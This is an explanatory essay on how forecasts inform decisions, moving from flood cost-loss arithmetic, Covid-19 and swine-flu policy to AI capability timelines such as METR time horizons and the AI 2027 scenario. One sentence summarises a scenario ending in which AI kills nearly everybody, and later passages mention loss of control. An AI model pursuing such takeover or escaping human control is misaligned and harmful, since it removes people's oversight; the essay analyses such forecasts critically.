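Suppose a city can put up flood barriers for £20 million, and a flood without them would do £100 million of damage. With the barriers up, the city pays £20 million whether or not the river floods. Without them, its expected loss is the probability of a flood times £100 million. The barriers are therefore cheaper on average when

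probability × £100 million > £20 million,

which means when the probability is above 20%. In general, if protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, the threshold for acting is *C*/*L*. The 17% in the road-salting experiments came from the same rule.

Suppose the city receives ten warnings, each giving a 30% chance of a flood. Heeding all ten costs £200 million. Ignoring them costs £300 million on average, because about three of the floods will happen. The city should therefore heed the warnings, even though about seven will be false alarms. Better calibration would not help, because about seven in ten well-calibrated 30% warnings are false alarms. If the ten occasions are independent, there is about a 15% chance of one flood or none, in which case the city will have spent more than it saved. Heeding each warning will still have been the right decision, but the mayor will find that very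 hard to explain.

The threshold rises if protection only partly works. Barriers that prevent half the damage save £50 million, so the city should act only if the probability is at least 40%, which rules out acting on the 30% warnings.

The probability at which a warning is worthwhile can also rise if false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add the share of people who comply with a warning to the calculation. In the simple case they work through, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. With the city's costs and full compliance, warning at 20% saves an average of £32 million per forecast, and warning only at 40% saves £30 million. But 40% of the warnings are false alarms under the lower threshold and 30% under the higher one. If that difference means half the public complies under the lower threshold and 70% under the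 higher one, the savings fall to £16 million and £21 million, and the city should warn less often.

People with different costs should act on the same forecast at different probabilities. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* points out that someone with an ensemble forecast can act at whatever probability matches their own *C*/*L*, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent, while someone with a single yes-or-no forecast can't choose a threshold. If a modeller reports a 15% chance of flooding as "no flood expected", she has made the decision for a hospital that would have moved its patients at 5%.

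### Accuracy and value

A forecast's value is how much it improves people's decisions, as distinct from its accuracy, which is how close it comes to what happens. To compare the value of two sets of warnings, the Australian weather research centre CAWCR counts a cost *C* for every warning, right or wrong, and a loss *L* for every event that occurs without one.

Suppose a city gets 100 forecasts and ten floods, each of which causes £100 million in damage if the city is unprotected. One forecaster never predicts a flood and is right 90 times. Another predicts 40 floods, including all ten real ones, and is right only 70 times. If barriers cost £20 million each time, the city spends £800 million acting on the second forecaster's warnings, but loses £1,000 million if it follows the first, so the less accurate forecaster is more valuable. If barriers cost £50 million each time, acting on the warnings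 would cost £2,000 million and the city would do better to ignore them. CAWCR notes that a forecast comes closest to the value of a perfect one when the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents (*C*/*L*) equals the event's usual frequency, here 10%. At that ratio, a city without a forecast would on average spend as much by always protecting itself as it would lose by never doing so.

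Officials can also use the ratio of cost to loss to decide how much to buy. Suppose a spare hospital bed costs £20,000 and leaving a patient without one causes a loss of £100,000. Another bed is worth buying if the chance that somebody will need it is above 20%, so the hospital should buy enough beds to cover demand with 80% probability. That number is well above the middle of the forecast, but it will be too low if the modeller's range is too narrow, as most ranges were during the pandemic.

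Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, scored Covid-19 forecasts by the decisions they would have supported. They imagined an official who relies entirely on one forecast to divide a fixed stock of some medical resource among the American states. She does best by giving every state the same forecast chance of having enough, because if one state were more likely to run short than another, moving a unit there would reduce the expected shortage. The forecast's score is how many more patients go without under her division than under one made by somebody who knew the true need in advance.

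In a scaled-up version of one of their examples, two states turn out to need 100 and 1,000 beds, and there are 1,000 to share. A forecast that the second state will need four times as many as the first leads the official to send 200 and 800. That leaves 200 patients without a bed. A perfect division would have left 100, so the forecast's score is the difference, 100. Doubling the forecast for both states would change neither the division nor the score. For this decision, it doesn't matter if the national total is badly wrong, provided the proportions are right.

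Gerding and colleagues applied the method to two-week forecasts of hospital admissions during the first Omicron wave, with an imaginary stock of 15,000 units. For 3 January 2022, near the peak, the JHUAPL-Bucky model ranked second of ten on the weighted interval score but third from last on allocation. Following its forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select, which ranked best on allocation, produced forecasts that were generally too low but better identified which states would be worst off.

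Over 13 weeks the two rankings were broadly similar, so accuracy is still a reasonable guide when nobody knows what decision a forecast will serve. No individual model did better than dividing the stock by population, though the Forecast Hub's ensemble did. The exercise is a little unfair to the modellers, who didn't know they would be scored this way. It also assumes that the resource treats patients and does not prevent infections, which avoids the problem of forecasts that change the outcome.

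### Reopening Melbourne

In September 2020 the Australian state of Victoria was coming out of a Covid-19 wave, and its government wanted to know when it could safely ease restrictions. *COVID-19 epidemic modelling for policy decision support in Victoria, Australia 2020–2021* (Scott, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2023) describes how the modelling team helped. Their model, like Report 9's, simulates individual people. The team ran it many times from different starting infections and kept 1,000 runs that roughly matched the recorded cases. They then continued each run twice, easing restrictions on 14 September in one version and on 28 September in the other.

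The virus died out in some runs and surged again in others, so the results were nearly useless as a forecast of October. But waiting two more weeks could more than halve the risk of a resurgence. The modellers did not need to know which of the 1,000 epidemics Victoria was in, because they compared the two dates across the same set. Much of the uncertainty applied equally to both options, so it did not affect the comparison. Scott and colleagues write that there may be "low uncertainty in what is a superior intervention" even when the projections are highly uncertain.

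The state kept its restrictions until 28 September, when it began easing them, and by November it had eliminated local transmission. The modelling was only part of the evidence the government considered, and state health department employees helped write the paper, so the paper can't establish how much difference the model made.

It also matters what "superior" means here. Two more weeks of restrictions are worth their cost if

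reduction in the probability of a resurgence × cost of a resurgence > cost of two more weeks.

If waiting two weeks cut the risk of a resurgence from 40% to 20%, it would be worthwhile as long as the delay did less than a fifth as much harm as a resurgence. If it cut the risk from 4% to 2%, the delay would have to do less than a fiftieth as much harm, even though the risk again halves. The model identified the safer date with some confidence, but it did not show whether waiting was worthwhile. To make the results more useful, Scott and colleagues agreed the scenarios with officials beforehand. They modelled an option only if the government was seriously considering it and existing data could not show whether it was better or worse.

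### Where the rule runs out

The cost-loss rule is a good way to learn why forecasts have value. Richardson teaches it for that purpose in *Predictability and economic value*, but says it has obvious limitations. The most awkward one for public decisions is that the loss, *L*, often includes things with no agreed price, such as deaths or a year of lost schooling. Gerding and colleagues add that their own score ignores fairness. Where there is no agreed price, officials can work backwards, as with the break-even value for preventing a death. At a 10% chance of disaster, £20 million of protection is worthwhile only if the disaster would be at least as bad as losing £200 million.

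The rule also minimises the average loss, so it suits a city that faces many small floods better than one that a single flood would bankrupt. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) instead examines how much forecasts reduce the worst total losses. A government that cares most about avoiding such losses may reasonably pay for protection even when the probability of a flood is below the usual threshold.

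When experts can't agree on a probability, a rough range may be enough, because their disagreement matters only if the threshold for acting lies inside that range. If they put the chance of a disaster anywhere from 2% to 20%, a city with a threshold of 1% should act and a city with a threshold of 30% should not, whichever expert is right.

The most useful departure from the rule is to ask whether the whole decision has to be made now. Suppose the city can spend £5 million on preparation and put up the barriers, for another £15 million, only if it later sees a clear sign that a flood is coming. Because it starts late, the barriers prevent only £80 million of the damage. The average costs, in millions of pounds, are then:

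| Chance of a flood | Do nothing | Protect now | Prepare and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 20 | 6.75 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 30 | 20 | 15.5 |
| 60% | 60 | 20 | 26 |

At a 10% probability, the city would do nothing under the simple rule, even though preparing is cheaper. Preparing and waiting is also never the worst option in the table, which makes it attractive to a mayor who has no idea what the probability is. An option like this, which does tolerably well in every plausible future, is called a robust choice.

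A policy choice can be robust only against scenarios that someone has considered. In Victoria's modelling of the early variants, a prompt lockdown always contained an outbreak, and a later lockdown took longer to contain it. The state followed this "go hard go early" policy three times in the first seven months of 2021, but the Delta variant then kept spreading despite a lockdown.

Preparing and waiting also needs a trigger, an observable event that the government agrees in advance will start or stop an action. Victoria's plan for living with Delta eased restrictions at set levels of vaccination, allowing small outdoor gatherings once 70% of people over 16 had had two doses and indoor ones at 80%. The government could count doses, so it did not have to forecast when the state would reach 80%. A rule for AI could similarly take effect when a system shows a specified ability, regardless of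 when that was forecast to happen. But a trigger has to come early enough to be useful. In the table's example, at a 10% chance of a flood, preparing and waiting beats doing nothing only if starting late reduces the protection by less than 35%.

### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 a new influenza virus infected perhaps 500 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One died and 12 others are known to have fallen ill. The virus resembled the one from 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans. By March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else.

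*The Swine Flu Affair*, written for the US health secretary in 1978 by Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reports that most of the experts who advised the CDC on 10 March 1976 privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They did not argue about those numbers at the meeting. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility". When David Mathews, the health secretary at the time, asked what the probability was, an official answered, "Unknown." Five days after the meeting, although nothing new had happened at Fort Dix, Mathews treated a pandemic as certain, writing to the White House budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

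The experts also estimated only the chance that the virus would spread, not how severe it would be. If the chances of spread and of 1918-level severity were each 2%, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was one in 2,500. If a repeat would kill a million people, the expected toll was still 400 deaths, so the low probability alone did not justify doing nothing.

One of the advisers, Reuel Stallones, later described the logic of the meeting as a table with four cells. The public would suffer only if a pandemic came and there was no vaccination programme, and would be healthy in the other three cases. In cost-loss terms, this sets *C* at zero, so the threshold for acting is also zero and any chance of a pandemic is enough. Mathews similarly explained that "unknown" had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough for action if there was time.

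The cost of acting, *C*, was not zero, since Sencer asked for $134 million for the programme. To justify that cost, the programme would have had to prevent $670 million in losses in a pandemic if the chance of one was 20%, and $6.7 billion if the chance was 2%. The $134 million leaves out side effects, the disruption of other health work and the damage to the CDC's reputation if no pandemic came.

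Sencer also combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers had to order eggs within about two weeks to grow enough vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to vaccinate more than 200 million people. At the meeting Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of preparing to give it. Nobody answered him, and President Ford announced the full programme that month.

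There were serious reasons to vaccinate at once. A shot takes two weeks to work, while flu can make people ill within days and air travel could spread it across the country. A colleague also reminded Sencer how it would look if people died and the public learned that officials had put the vaccine "in the refrigerator". In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made the vaccine and tied mass vaccination to an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics told them that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of such a trigger. That might have been too slow, and such a claim is easy to make after the event. But Sencer's own plan also took time, and vaccinations started only in October, after trouble over children's doses and the manufacturers' legal liability.

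More than 40 million people were vaccinated against swine flu before the US government suspended the programme on 16 December 1976. The programme's surveillance system had found a link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. *Flu Flop*, a January 1977 opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson, put the number of cases at several hundred. The pandemic never came. When officials reviewed the programme in June and July, the chance of a pandemic was still "unknown". They had never stated what would change their minds, so the continued absence of swine flu did not count as a reason to stop.

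### February 2020

British ministers did much less, despite a much more alarming warning. Hallett says in *Module 2 Report* that all four UK governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would be infected, with very many deaths. Scientists already knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing more serious illness there than official figures showed. Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". None of the governments planned for a lockdown, even as it became clear that they could not test and trace people on the scale needed.

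A reasonable worst case doesn't come with a probability, so British ministers could not have compared it directly with a threshold for acting. This made it hard to decide on an expensive step such as closing the country in early February, but it hardly mattered for cheap ones such as expanding testing and drafting lockdown plans. If those cost a hundredth of what they might save, a 1% chance of the worst case would have justified them.

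Preparing in stages would have been sensible for both swine flu and Covid-19, given what officials knew at the time. The conclusion that the Americans acted at too low a probability and the British waited for too high a one depends heavily on knowing that swine flu disappeared and Covid-19 didn't. Hallett applies a similar standard to Omicron. Although the outcome was better than many people feared, she criticises the governments for having no detailed plans for a variant that escaped the vaccines, because a more severe one would have been disastrous.

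However, a trigger alone would not have been enough for Britain to act in time in February 2020. If ministers had agreed to act once the virus was spreading within the country, they would still have learned of the spread late because there was so little testing. The United States had the opposite problem in 1976, when it had better flu surveillance than ever before but officials had not agreed on what to do with the results.

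Fear of false alarms explains less of either failure than one might expect. Some CDC staff worried in 1976 about being accused of "crying wolf", but they were more afraid of having a vaccine and not using it. For Britain, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry blames poor surveillance, misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. Its summary does not mention a fear of overreacting, but few politicians would admit to such a fear in testimony, so it may still have played a part. Lack of information was not the whole problem either, because the inquiry found that the governments repeated many of the same mistakes in the autumn, when they had far better data and ample warning of a second wave.

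## What AI forecasts reach governments, and how are they made?

SPI-M-O compared epidemic modelling from several teams before British ministers saw it. AI forecasts usually reach governments without such a comparison. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that most of these forecasts appear on research groups' blogs, online forums and prediction platforms rather than in academic journals, yet shape expectations in government. Companies also send governments their own forecasts. In a March 2025 response to a US government consultation on AI policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

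An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined capability, given in full as a probability distribution over dates. Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forecasters define AGI differently, so two dates for AGI may refer to different events.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the trend on which many other forecasts rest. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts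 each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *k* is 1, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model is usually several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do half of what an employee does in two days, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and its human testers are new to each problem, like freelancers on their first day. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. The 50% success rate is also an average, and results vary a lot between tasks.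 GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because difficulty rises fairly steadily above 30 minutes, this finding casts more doubt on the growth rate measured while horizons were rising from 2 to 30 minutes than on the growth rate since.

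### From 16 hours to a working month

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January METR had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger set as "nearly saturated".

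Suppose a model's horizon is exactly 16 hours, and an official wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a working month. That would take about 3.4 doublings, so the answer depends on the doubling time. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, while the trend from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates four months and Eli Lifland estimates four and a half.

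| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | June 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 months | Spring 2028 |

The forecast dates also depend on the starting point. If the true horizon was 32 hours, which METR's tasks could not have shown, each date comes one doubling time earlier. An official who wants AI to succeed 80% of the time must start from a shorter horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique of these forecasts, Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.4 doublings, or 21.5 months at four months per doubling, instead of 13.5 months.

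METR has since tried to raise the limit on what its tests can measure. It published its next assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the assessment includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The judgement needed for such work is hard to score automatically, which is one reason the earlier tasks required so little of it.

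### What happens on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, offers a check on the benchmark. It uses company records to estimate how often AI agents complete OpenAI's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work is therefore only around two or three hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

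Naam uses company data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. After allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, he gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of this gap was foreseeable, because a specialist may finish a task up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If the full tenfold difference applies, the unexplained error is a factor of three or four, much smaller than Naam's headline figures suggest. That is about two doublings, or eight months at one doubling every four months.

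His claim about growth would matter more. He finds that from June to October OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly than the benchmark trend implies. But by October OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at that success rate, which is below 80%, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Both can be true if agents' occasional success on long tasks is improving faster than their reliability on short ones. METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks, so if the two trends differ on real work, that would be a good reason not to extend the benchmark to a whole job.

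### Surveys and panels

AI Impacts, a research group, asks large numbers of AI researchers when they expect particular milestones. In its 2023 survey, the median estimate was a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Between the two surveys, the estimate for "full automation of labor" moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

Sarma and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence in two ways. In their summary, the term means machines that outperform humans at every task, but in a later chapter it means machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, wording they take from an older survey. They also give two explanations for the 69-year gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (2047) and full automation (2116). In the summary, they write that full automation comes later because it requires companies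 to adopt the technology. In the chapter on methods, they use the gap as an example of how much the wording of a question changes the answer. If the wording is responsible, neither date deserves much weight.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts, which makes changes of opinion easier to follow. In the first results, from November 2025, the median expert expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". That forecast is hard to score, but the panel also answered questions with clear outcomes. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% at most. Reporting only the median would hide this disagreement.

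Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, had a median date for AGI of about 2033 in early 2026, compared with about 2070 in 2020. Metaculus needs an event it can verify, so its criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, which probably makes its dates earlier.

### The AI Futures Project

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. It was more a scenario than the group's central forecast. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for this "intelligence explosion" had already moved to 2028, and that the other contributors' medians were later still. He suggested reading the story as an outcome at the 80th percentile for speed.

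The group has since built a model that forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first the model relied on METR's time horizon, so its forecasts depended on someone's judgement of what horizon an Automated Coder needs. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his figure for the 80% horizon from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

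The modellers now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They subtract one from the uplift before extrapolating, so that no benefit counts as zero. In an invented example, engineers work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. After 18 months it is 4, and engineers work five times as fast. The modellers still have to choose the uplift at which human engineers become dispensable. If they choose nine instead of five, the forecast date is six months later.

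Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecast sharply in November 2026. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so, like a scenario, it leaves out governments' decisions about whether to slow it.

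Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of test results. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI was making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

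That estimate is much less certain than it sounds. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain, the speed-up due to AI could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

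Staff opinion can't replace the missing data. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, and had good reason for this because experienced programmers in its 2025 trial were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

### Individual judgement

The dates that company leaders predict get the most attention and come with the least explanation. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that within one to two years AI would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields. He argues that AI will progress this fast because models that are good at coding and research help to build better ones, but he gave a date without a probability, so his forecast can't be checked for calibration. AI researcher Yann LeCun,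 who thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence, said in 2024 that reaching it would take "several years if not a decade" and possibly much longer.

Alexander gives a more explicit forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which he had published by June 2026. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He therefore thinks a date outside 2027–2045 is as likely as one inside it.

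A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It usually doesn't come from a model, and people often leave out the deadline and what they would count as doom. Statements about losing control of AI are unclear in the same way. *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi's blog post collecting reactions to METR's assessment, quotes Lifland's worry that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Clearer questions do not remove the disagreement. In a tournament on existential risks, experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions) still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

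### How much disagreement comes from definitions?

| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the website's own criteria | Median of about 2033 |
| Alexander, by June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
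| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions, which account for a 69-year gap within the AI Impacts survey alone. Alexander also distinguishes what AI could do from what it does. His median estimate is that once AI can do 90% of knowledge work, it will take another ten years before it is doing half of it. He could therefore honestly tell one minister to expect AGI in the mid-2030s and another to expect its main effect on jobs in the mid-2040s.

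But different definitions don't account for why the AI Futures Project is much more confident than Alexander about the next year or so. Automating *all* white-collar work is harder than being able to do 90% of it, so it should be less likely by any given date. Yet the group gives the harder event a 35–65% chance before 2028, and Alexander gave the easier one 25% by 2027. Some of the gap may be because METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared between the two forecasts. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

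### Compared with an epidemic model

A time-horizon trend resembles the straight line that Jianhong Wu's group fitted to Italian data in March 2020. It doesn't include a cause of growth, so it can't show what a policy would change. The AI Futures model does include one, because in it AI speeds up the research that improves AI. However, nobody has measured how much progress extra research effort produces when computing power is scarce, and Alexander calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. Epidemiologists also know that an epidemic must slow down as it runs out of susceptible people. AI developers could run short of data or computing power, but forecasters disagree about whether that would slow progress much, or when.

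The greatest difference is that AGI forecasts can't be scored against repeated outcomes. The US Forecast Hub scored its models on 79 weeks of deaths, but AGI will arrive once, if at all, and nobody has a record of forecasting it. Forecasters can build a record on smaller questions, such as next year's test scores, but Sarma and colleagues warn that this skill may not carry over to a vague event many years away. They also found that nobody had systematically tried to reproduce the influential models or test them with different assumptions.

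AI forecasts rely on worse data than Covid-19 forecasts did. Covid-19 deaths were undercounted at first but still measured the epidemic, whereas AI benchmarks lose their value as models approach full marks or when the questions leak into the training data. On one popular test, GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions before. AI companies also hold much of the best evidence about AI's effect on research.

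Independence is also a problem. AI companies sell the products whose progress they forecast, and they sometimes pay for the tests, whereas most of SPI-M-O's modellers worked at universities and did not sell vaccines. OpenAI funded a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only when OpenAI announced a new model's score. RAND's review is not fully independent of the industry either, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text. Its human authors say they checked every citation and saw no systematic bias in the models' errors.

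Sarma and colleagues consider specific dates the least reliable kind of forecast, but they consider the general shift towards earlier dates robust because surveys, prediction platforms and models all show it. They overstate how independent these methods are. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR, and Alexander relies on METR's graph and mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. The review also cites an "independent" European assessment that RAND itself published and that draws on the same evidence. Agreement between these forecasts is therefore weaker confirmation than their number suggests, as it is with epidemic models that share an assumption.

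### The record so far

Older AI forecasts were poor. An analysis of 95 AI predictions, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of past predictions that had failed. Forecasters tended to predict that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were writing.

Recent forecasts have often erred in the other direction, by expecting progress to be too slow. The date in the AI Impacts survey moved 13 years closer in a single year, and the Metaculus date moved nearly four decades closer in about six. These revisions don't prove that the earlier dates were wrong, because AGI has not arrived, but a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction was probably slow to take in the evidence. Specialists also underestimated the pace of progress in 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards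 Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Kokotajlo had given roughly a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported.

Kokotajlo has the best-known record of successes. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he described the next five years of AI in a blog post that Alexander considers largely right. Alexander also notes that US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI victories over people at the board game Diplomacy came years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and that the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. Alexander was already a volunteer on Kokotajlo's project when he gave this verdict, and the post is one success picked from many people's predictions, so it is weaker evidence than a set of forecasts collected in advance.

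*AI 2027* gets opposite grades on two measures. The group itself estimates that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the story. That grade depends on the 1.7 estimate and would be lower if the true figure were near the bottom of METR's range. Naam compares the length of tasks that AI can complete and finds that the story overestimated performance on real research more than 100-fold.

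The group's dates have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI moved from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and his forecasts for automated coding and research then moved earlier during 2026. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but shifts of two or three years within 12 months suggest that any range much narrower than that would be overconfident. Sarma and colleagues think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice to decision-makers. This seems to conflict with their warning that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late.

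## How have governments used and misread AI forecasts?

The difference between 2027 and 2030 caused a dispute in Washington, though Sarma and colleagues think it matters little to decision-makers. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said he now expected AGI "around 2030", and a White House adviser reacted as though *AI 2027* had misled him. The expected date had moved, but by less than the paper's title suggests.

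Officials have cited AI forecasts as reasons for worry, for calm and for a more flexible European budget, but it is much harder to find a law, budget or order that a forecast changed. Citing a forecast shows only that an official knew of it. As with Iceland's epidemic curves, a forecast influenced a government only if a decision would have been different without it. By that test, the best-known AI forecasts of 2025 had little documented influence.

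### The likeliest year and the middle year

In *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten's launch summary, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and events then move very fast. The story has two endings. In one, the companies race ahead and AI kills nearly everybody, and in the other they slow down and keep control. The British slide of October 2020 lacked paired scenarios like these, which start from the same technology and differ in what people decide.

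On a podcast for Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, Kokotajlo called the story "a scenario forecast" and one of many possible futures. The phrase blurs the two terms, but the authors did have probabilities in mind. They thought 2027 was roughly the mode, the single most likely year, which commits a forecaster to much less than it seems to. Suppose she gives these probabilities for the arrival of AGI:

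| Year | Probability | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later years, or never | 45% | |

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, a smaller chance of arriving in any other single year, and a cumulative chance that passes 50% in 2030. Her mode is 2027, although that year is 80% likely to be wrong, and her median is 2030. She can honestly write a story set in 2027 and then tell an interviewer that she expects AGI around 2030. A journalist who compares the two statements will report a three-year delay, although the forecast has not changed.

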